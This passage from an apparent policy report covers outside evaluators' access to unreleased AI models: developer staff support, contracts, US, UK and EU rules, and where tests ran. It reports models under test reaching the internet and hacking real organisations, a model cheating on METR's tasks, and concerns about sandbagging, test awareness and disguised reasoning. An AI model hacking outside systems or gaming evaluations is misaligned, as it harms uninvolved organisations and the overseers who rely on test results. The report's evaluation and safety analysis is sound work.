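| Has it hidden or retained an ability it does not show? | Fine-tuning on any examples, as well as prompts | Testers need correct solutions, and fine-tuning sometimes fails |
| Does it have an unknown hidden behaviour? | Control over how text reaches the model, with activations as a supplement | Even good tools often miss well-concealed behaviour |
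| Does it behave well only because it recognises a test? | Editing of its reasoning, plus activations and steering | Steering may itself cause misbehaviour |
| What could a thief do with the weights? | Extensive fine-tuning, by the evaluator or by the developer under outside review | A thief may try harder or know better methods |

Outside evaluators can answer all of these questions without a copy of the weights, provided that the developer builds the necessary interface and the evaluator trusts it to serve the right model. An evaluator without that trust has a case for holding a copy, and so does a government institute whose test questions are too secret to send to a company's servers. For other evaluators, the practical obstacle is that developers rarely offer fine-tuning, activations or steering, even through an interface that does not expose the weights.

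## What must the developer's own staff contribute?

The developer's staff have to build every interface that an outside tester uses. Even a test that needs only prompts and replies takes up their time, because they must open the account, keep an unfinished model running, answer questions about it and read the evaluator's draft. Little of this work appears in a system card, though it often determines how much a tester gets done in a week.

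### Setting up the account and keeping it working

A tester's account needs exemptions from the rules for ordinary customers. Employees have to issue credentials for a model the company has not announced and raise the limit on how fast the account can send requests. They also have to keep the company's security systems from locking the tester out, because testing can involve behavior that would eventually get an ordinary customer banned. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company turned off its banning system for UK AISI, which spent months trying to get dangerous biological information past OpenAI's safeguards.

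Switching off the filters usually takes more than one setting, because a product has several layers of protection and a tester may want to examine only one. OpenAI disabled particular protections so that UK AISI could test the others, and built new configurations as results came in. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of versions from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers also saw the filters' scores live, so they could tell whether a change to a prompt had helped, whereas an outsider would see only another refusal.

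The two sides must also agree on who keeps the records. Evaluators often want the developer to store nothing, because stored test questions could end up in training data. The developer then has to make an exception to its normal logging. But records are also useful for safety. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the transcripts of old runs and discovered that its models had attacked real organisations during tests. An evaluator who insists on zero retention should therefore keep complete transcripts itself.

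Unreleased models run on software that is still changing, and often only the developer's engineers can find out what has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI warned METR about a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that METR could not have learned about from the test scores.

Developers can also advise testers on elicitation, or how to get good work out of a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better at long hacking exercises when its harness (the software around the model, which METR calls a scaffold) used compaction. Compaction preserves the important parts of a long record, and an evaluator who left it out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now sends evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own programming software.

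Evaluators should still check advice from the developer's staff. In METR's rough comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, far shorter than in METR's own. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different work.

Finally, staff check the evaluator's draft for confidential information. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report after OpenAI's review: details of the company's answers about the model, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent on 1 August. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers lost some of the material they would need to judge OpenAI's answers themselves.

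### The 2025 work with CAISI and UK AISI

OpenAI's work with the American and British institutes in 2025 is the best-documented case of this kind of cooperation. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and used it to learn how the system was built. After the release, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. It first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then bypassed those protections with a method that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. To make repairs that quickly, a developer needs engineers who know the product and a contact who can reach them immediately.

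UK AISI's work on biological misuse was more in-depth. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, unreleased safeguard prototypes and its internal guidance on biological misuse. The institute could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety-monitor models to see how they reached their decisions. Staff from both sides met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they repeated the process.

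UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led engineers to change the product, others led the company to correct how it enforced its policies, and others led it to train its filters further. One contact person could not have done all of this work. By the end, according to OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have caught a real attacker.

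This is a company's account of its own success. UK AISI confirms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and that this helped its evaluations. It gives no figures, and nobody ran the same tests without the companies' help, so it is hard to know how much the meetings contributed.

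UK AISI also had advantages that no attacker would have, and OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. The number of reports therefore indicates how much the work helped with repairs, but not how easily an attacker could have broken in.

Anthropic describes a similar relationship with the same institutes. During critical phases, it kept daily communication channels open and held frequent technical discussions. One finding led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability. Anthropic and OpenAI both conclude that long collaborations can achieve more than one-off tests. This is plausible, because testers who already know how a company's safeguards fit together do not have to start again with each model.

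### Why answers can matter as much as access

A tester can measure what a model did, but may need someone at the company to explain how far to trust the measurement. METR sent OpenAI a set of written questions about GPT-5 in 2025, which it called an assurance checklist. According to the system card that OpenAI published with the model, METR's assessment depended on three assumptions:

- Training had not given GPT-5 an incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise mislead the test.
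- There was no reason to expect a large jump in its ability to sandbag or to sabotage research.
- METR's results were consistent with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen.

OpenAI answered, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning, and knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance.

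The answer about disguised reasoning affects how to interpret the other evidence. An automated monitor reviewed 789 of METR's runs and found no clear sign of sandbagging. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to write innocent-looking reasoning, that result would be very weak evidence against sandbagging, and METR might not have been able to detect the training from the transcripts. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in one run it correctly identified METR's task by name.

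METR says OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says greater access and better methods made the evaluation more meaningful than evaluations of past models.

METR had to rely on the company's information again in June 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not get a robust time horizon. METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

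Evaluators using this method mostly cannot check the answers. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated that it had not independently verified OpenAI's assurances and had assumed they were true. A company might lie, or it might be mistaken. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of the company's training runs to train on a model's chain of thought. Before Anthropic discovered this, an employee could have answered METR's question about training pressure honestly and still been wrong. For an answer to be reliable, someone has to check the training records.

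METR extended the approach to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report*, the May 2026 study of rogue deployments. Between February and March, the four companies gave METR access to internal models and their chains of thought, and answered questions with non-public information. OpenAI only had to update its answers for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol that June, which presumably took less work than starting again.

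Staff can also answer questions about training before there is a finished model to test. According to the GPT-5 system card, METR noted that if it had found significant risks, the best time to reduce them would already have passed.

### Keeping the model inside the test

Developers and evaluators must also prevent a model from doing damage outside its test, and in 2026 they failed several times. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour. It found worrying transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had reached the internet and then broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs involved a test environment run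 by Irregular, and the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In four of the runs, the fictional company the model was meant to attack shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the sixth, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

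Anthropic attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but machines in the test environment were online without either company knowing. Irregular had chosen the fictional company's name, and Anthropic's prompt had set the models no limits on where they could look. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand, watching the logs live or reading more transcripts could have helped prevent the incidents, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

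Irregular had the same problem with two other clients. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta blamed its evaluation partner for a test in which its model got online and hacked an outside organisation. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that in an Irregular test for OpenAI, the model broke into a website with the same name as its fictional target. Irregular attributed all three cases to the same fault in its test environment. The company declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients, Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular has roughly 45 employees, and one recurring mistake there affected three of the largest developers.

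A correct configuration would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should isolate the environment from the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation. Before the real runs, they should have the model try to break out under close human supervision. They should also confirm that every task has a solution, because models often look for forbidden routes when a task is impossible. The prompt should set limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, instead of making claims about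 the environment that may be false. During the runs, an automatic monitor should follow the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and should alert a person and end the run when the model exceeds its limits.

These rules are sensible, but most of the extra work falls on the evaluator and may take time from an already short testing window. The developer has to help too. Evaluators cannot monitor a model's thinking unless the developer shows it to them. Anthropic has built a classifier for its own tests that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out, and sharing it would save each evaluator from building one. Anthropic admits that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

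### Engineering cost or lack of will

Outside testers have often received far less help than UK AISI did in 2025, and people in the field disagree about why. In 2024, Jack Clark attributed the problem to engineering, calling such testing "very difficult to implement". Anthropic had also said that its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support. A participant in that work later recalled in an online discussion that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models just when METR needed a model that was always available and could handle many requests. Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their points of contact. A commenter in the same discussion disagreed that sharing a model is hard in general, arguing that once a developer has set everything up, giving access takes one click.

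METR said in a 2024 comment that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise, especially for work that would take little of its time, such as reviewing a company's test plan or having a METR employee observe the company's processes. METR has an interest in wider access, but it also admitted that it was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations for all the leading companies at short notice.

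The engineering work required is a good explanation for the lack of unusual interfaces. OpenAI had to do custom work to give UK AISI its access in 2025, and an interface for fine-tuning or steering an unreleased model would probably take more. The work involved does little to explain why a company will not answer written questions, since OpenAI answered METR's most critical questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in five days. Evaluators' fees don't explain much in METR's case either, because METR refuses payment.

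Within about a year of Clark's remark, Anthropic was at times in daily contact with government testers. Better infrastructure may account for some of the change, but the company had evidently decided the work was worth its employees' time. Safeguard testing also gives a developer a list of faults to fix. A test of whether a model is too dangerous to release offers less commercial benefit and could delay the launch. Lack of will therefore seems the better explanation when developers leave questions unanswered or don't provide basic access, while the effort required matters more for deep access.

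The incidents of 2026 give developers another reason for caution, since a badly run test can harm organisations that never agreed to take part. Anthropic's pause was therefore reasonable, but it also stopped outside testers from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models until Anthropic let them resume.

### Which tasks need people in the same room

Staff can do almost all of these tasks remotely, including issuing credentials, raising limits and switching off filters. METR and OpenAI exchanged questions and answers in writing, and drafts and corrections are also written. When something breaks, a shared chat channel with the right engineers is more useful than a weekly call. Regular calls are better suited to work like UK AISI's, in which testers and engineers discuss a set of findings before the next round of attacks.

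Containment is more demanding because someone may have to stop a run at any hour. Irregular works from Tel Aviv, which is normally ten hours ahead of San Francisco, so when a test goes wrong there in the morning, it is the middle of the night in California. An automatic cut-off and a person on call at each company would probably help more than a visiting engineer.

The best reason to meet in person is to check the developer's answers about training. METR took OpenAI's assurances on trust, and another call would not have changed that. To verify them, someone from METR would have had to examine training records that OpenAI may be unwilling to send outside the company. Employees could show those records by video or in an office, but either way they would choose what the evaluator saw unless the evaluator could search the records independently.

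## What do contracts and laws oblige developers to provide?

Outside testers get access to an unreleased model because the developer chooses to give it or because a contract or statute requires it. So far, nearly all access has been voluntary or contractual. Most laws that mention outside testers require only that the developer tell the public whether it used any.

### Goodwill and contract

Contracts also depend on goodwill, since a developer signs only the ones it wants. If a developer that has promised nothing changes its mind about access, it can close the evaluator's account the same day. A contract may give the evaluator notice or the right to finish its tests, but only if the evaluator negotiated those terms.

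Companies also make public promises that bind them weakly or not at all. Charnock and colleagues note that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, a set of company pledges published by the British government, include external evaluations. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge. Such a general promise would not entitle an evaluator to a particular checkpoint or number of days of testing.

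The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, goes no further than recommending outside assessments "where appropriate." It describes its members' practices as emerging because no prescribed standards exist yet.

### What the usual clauses do to a test

Evaluators and developers rarely publish whole contracts, but OpenAI's sample clauses and METR's accounts of its work show what the main terms do.

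The scope clause defines which model the evaluator will examine and what it may try to find out. It protects the developer from an open-ended investigation, but it can stop an evaluator from following up on an unexpected finding. A biology tester who notices that a model lies about its work may not be allowed to investigate the lying. In METR's review of gpt-oss, OpenAI's 14-day limit ruled out slower experiments before METR had proposed any. Some contracts add rules of engagement, which specify what testers may attack and how. Since the break-ins of 2026, these rules also have to specify which systems the model itself may access.

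Confidentiality clauses cover what the evaluator sees. They may also control how the evaluator gets access, for example by requiring expiring accounts or secure reading rooms. These precautions can make a developer more willing to offer deep access, but confidentiality clauses can also limit what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's sample clauses keep a model's outputs confidential until its release. On a plain reading, the outputs stay confidential indefinitely if the company decides not to release the model. The public might then never learn what the testers found, even if their findings were the reason for the decision.

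A review clause lets the developer read the report before publication. Some clauses allow the developer only to comment or remove confidential details, while others require its approval. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would not interfere with the conclusions, even though this protection mattered most to METR's independence. A deadline for the developer's review would help, because without one a company can delay a critical report until after the launch without refusing to approve it.

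Redactions do less harm when the evaluator can describe them, as METR did for its GPT-5 report. If a contract forbade the evaluator from mentioning redactions, readers could not tell whether a report was complete.

The usual safeguard on payment is a contract term that makes the fee independent of the result. This prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. METR avoids this motive by taking no payment, though it still depends on the companies for access. Its policy requires donors, so a commercial firm such as Irregular could not easily copy it.

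Liability clauses set out who pays if a test causes damage. Models under test have broken into the systems of real organisations, so these clauses matter more than they may once have seemed to. A contract can divide the cost between developer and evaluator, but it can't limit the claims of a victim who never signed it. Full liability could drive small evaluators out of hacking tests, because a firm of 45 people can't cover a large loss. If evaluators had no liability, they would have less reason to check that a test environment is offline. Insurance would be the obvious compromise, provided insurers are willing to offer it.

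Finally, the value of the other clauses depends on the termination clause. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. If a developer may end the work at any time without giving a reason, the agreed testing window lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. Developers need to be able to stop a dangerous run immediately. A better clause would allow this but let the evaluator say publicly that it had not finished testing.

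The AEF-1 standard gives evaluators minimum terms to ask for. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement of "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This sensibly ties the depth of access to what is being tested, so a search for hidden abilities would justify more access than a check of refusals. Like AEF-1's 20-business-day benchmark, the requirement is binding only if a contract includes it, and the two sides can still disagree about what is "sufficient". But an evaluator that has publicly adopted the standard can cite it when turning down worse terms, and a developer that refuses the standard's terms has to explain why.

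### The American agreements

The US institute's first agreements with developers date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their release. The institute would also do joint research with the companies and, working with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

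On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the two sides had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. They allow tests before and after release and support testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part, supplementing the institute's small staff.

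NIST adds that developers "frequently" provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, but it doesn't say that the agreements require this. Its announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and doesn't mention a minimum testing period, a particular checkpoint, or any duty to fix what CAISI finds. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) also calls the earlier agreements voluntary, and nothing since then has made them compulsory.

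A month later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models pass a threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

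The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and stay within it. The full period would roughly match the 20-business-day benchmark, because 30 days contain at least 20 weekdays. The timing of access is better than its length, because access comes before even a limited release. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance and creates no rights enforceable in court.

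The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework calls for raw reasoning, help from the developer's staff or models without safeguards.

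Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to what it sets up, including classified tests and a review period run by the government. A developer may find it awkward to skip a review that its competitors accept, particularly if it hopes to sell to the government. Even if developers take part, other outsiders would have no role in judging the NSA's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes giving the assessment to research centres that the government already funds and that don't depend on developers' money, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. This seems a good way to catch errors, though the proposal concedes that another assessor would take more time and resources.

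### Britain's access depends on two parties

UK AISI also tests models by agreement with developers, without statutory authority. Reports in September 2026 showed that its access depended on the US government as well as the developers. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

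Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations had access. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

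The White House had nominally asked only to review models first, but a review of up to 30 days could easily use up all the time before a launch, since many testing windows last about a week. In October the administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The companies and Trump's spokespeople had not responded to Reuters.

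UK AISI lost access because a foreign government asked Anthropic to withhold it, and the institute had no legal right to object. Nothing in these reports suggests that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its findings. A binding contract might have helped, although a company in Anthropic's position would probably have wanted a clause that excused it when its own government intervened. A British statute requiring access would make the conflict more direct, because a company cannot obey both one government's order to share a model and another's order to withhold it. According to Business Standard, the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

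### European law

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests before release. Its AI Act applies the strictest duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls in this category. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act does not specify whether the developer's own staff or outsiders do this.

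The EU's code of practice is more specific. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluation, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves, before they put it on the European market. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They can also skip it if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one, though they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The first exception is reasonable for minor updates, but the developer initially judges whether the models are similar enough,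 and the GPT-5.5 figures on lying showed how much behaviour can change from one model to the next. The second exception accounts for the small number of evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

The code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Commission does not have to interpret "appropriate" using the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. If "best practice", the lowest standard the code accepts, means whatever leading developers now do, an interface that only accepts prompts might provide enough access.

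Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model after release, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it can also give testers more access than an ordinary customer has.

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission test models itself. It can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code, and sets the deadline. It may also appoint independent experts, so a private evaluator could in principle test a model under the Commission's authority. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on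 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power is compulsory and goes further than any of the published American terms, but the Commission has to open a particular inquiry and give reasons to use it. Developers do not have to submit each new model and wait for a result. The Act's duties also apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover one that a developer uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

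### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess that risk. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to involve any.

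SB 53 can still make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to outside tests before release and it skips them, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can avoid this by changing the framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Cautious lawyers may therefore prefer vague frameworks. The law also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, which gives officials, but not evaluators, some of the information that evaluators want.

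New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's SB 53 closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to test a model before release.

States can also act after something has gone wrong. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control". A lawsuit may reveal internal records that no evaluator has seen, but long after evaluators could have used them in a test.

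OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to oversee those controls, have an outside party assess them, and have an independent board committee receive reports from both the team and the outside party. The outside audit covers the company's practices. Doing it well might require testing a model, but the four commitments don't mention access to one before release.

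The 308-word Accord has no legal force. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. It has still had some influence, since OpenAI cited it when announcing agreements with four outside evaluators that November. The Accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

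### Which needs each instrument secures

The table compares these instruments with the five things testers need. "Open" means that the published terms leave the matter to the parties.

| Instrument | Checkpoint before release | Time | Depth | Staff help | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract, with or without AEF-1 | If agreed | If agreed | If agreed | If agreed | If agreed |
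| CAISI agreements | Yes, but not binding | Open | Open, though developers often reduce safeguards | Open | Sharing encouraged |
| UK AISI's arrangements | Voluntary | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, for covered models | Up to 30 days, no minimum | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| EU code, for signatories | Yes, with two exceptions | Usually at least 20 business days | "Appropriate" | Adequate resources, in general terms | "Appropriate" |
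| Article 92 of the AI Act | No routine access | Commission sets the deadline for access | Can include source code | Not specified | Yes, on request |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | For the public and the state |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | Open, for an audit of controls |

Contracts and laws give help from the developer's staff the weakest protection. This may not matter much while relations are good, since engineers who want a test to succeed will usually answer questions. It would matter a great deal if developers were compelled to cooperate, because a reluctant developer could hand over the model on time and then take a week to reply to every report of a fault.

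### Should access be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal duty is that a developer can withdraw voluntary access after an unwelcome finding. There is little public evidence that any developer has done so, and UK AISI lost access in September for a different reason. But evaluators may still fear retaliation, and one less candid than METR about its dependence on the companies might soften a report without telling anyone. A right to test the next model would reduce that pressure.

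Competition is another reason for a binding rule. A developer that waits four weeks for outside tests may lose customers to one that waits three days, even if both would prefer the longer test. A rule that binds them equally removes that disadvantage. Robinson told KSL that new model generations now arrive within weeks of each other, which leaves little time to discover that a voluntary system has failed.

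Opponents worry most about speed and rigidity. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". A few days would be too short for most tests of long tasks.

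Rigid rules could also keep bad tests in use. If a law had named METR's task suite in 2025, evaluators would have had to keep running it after GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made the results unreliable, while the more important question of why the model cheated went unstudied. Developers would also have had years to train their models for the test.

Mandatory testing also gives power to whoever runs the tests. China already requires security assessments for many public AI services, and Carvao notes that this system is closely tied to information control. Critics in the United States have a milder worry. According to the Associated Press, staff at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and some observers fear that officials could alter or mute their findings. If the law required developers to submit models to a body that publishes nothing, the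 public would know little more than it does now.

These objections are much stronger against a law that prescribes tests than against one that guarantees access. A statute could require developers to give evaluators a near-final version of the model, a minimum number of days to test it and prompt answers to written questions, and let evaluators choose their methods. The EU code already takes roughly this approach. Carvao suggests that Congress define a narrow class of models and risks, protect trade secrets, set time limits and require public reports. Contracts could still cover details that are hard to write into law, such as how an evaluator steers a particular model's activations. But such a law would need enough evaluators to use the access, and METR was already short of capacity in 2024.

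A federal law of this kind is unlikely to pass soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to avoid a filibuster after the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 elections. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches" might win that much support. None of these would give outside testers access to a model before its release.

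## Which tests have been done remotely, and which on the developer's premises?

Evaluators have done almost all of the published pre-release tests remotely. Tests about nuclear weapons are an exception because the questions are secret, and an American government agency has run them on Claude in a classified setting. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research also sent staff into Anthropic and OpenAI to attack the companies' monitoring systems and investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, but this work was not pre-release testing.

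| Exercise | Where the testers worked | What they had access to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Apparently remote | Helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes, the reasoning of safety monitors | Several months |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Remote | Two checkpoints, reasoning, written answers | 10 days |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5, 2026 | Remote | Two checkpoints with the biology filter off | 8 days |
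| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Remote | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw chain of thought, written answers | Not stated |
| US nuclear security agency, Claude, from 2024 | Classified government setting | The model, questioned about nuclear weapons | Not stated |
| METR, Anthropic's monitoring, 2026 | "Inside Anthropic" | Internal systems | Three weeks |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI's premises | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | 21 July to 11 August |
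| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack, 2026 | OpenAI's premises | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Six days over three visits |

### Tests over a remote connection

In a remote test, only the model runs on the developer's servers, so an evaluator can work on a large scale without using the developer's machines for the rest of the test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes Hawk, its software for running evaluations in the cloud. METR has published Hawk for others to use, including at least one government unit.

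Developers have sent sensitive material over remote connections. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought through an API under a standard non-disclosure agreement, which OpenAI evidently considered enough protection. A month later, for the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had outsiders come to its premises to read raw reasoning. Most of that reasoning came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which probably explains the extra caution.

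UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is the best evidence that testers and developers can cooperate closely at a distance. Some of their roughly weekly meetings may have been in person, but the testing itself depended on accounts, prototypes and filter settings that OpenAI's engineers could change without the testers being on site.

Remote testing makes containment harder to check, because the evaluator often builds the test environment and the developer may not know what that environment is connected to. Irregular's tests went wrong in this way. Testing on the developer's own systems does not guarantee containment either, since the attack on Hugging Face began on OpenAI's systems.

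Governments in different countries have also tested models together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise of an international network of AI safety institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that was already public. Such an exercise can show whether institutes get the same results from the same tests, but it provides little evidence about cooperation with developers, because anyone could download the model. The joint American and British test of an unreleased model later that year is more relevant here, because it required a developer to give two governments access before a launch.

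### Tests on government premises

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a classified setting in 2024, according to Anthropic. Good questions about weapon design, and their correct answers, may be classified, so officials cannot send them to a company's ordinary servers. Instead, officials with security clearances question the model through a computer system cleared for secret material, which either runs the model or connects to it.

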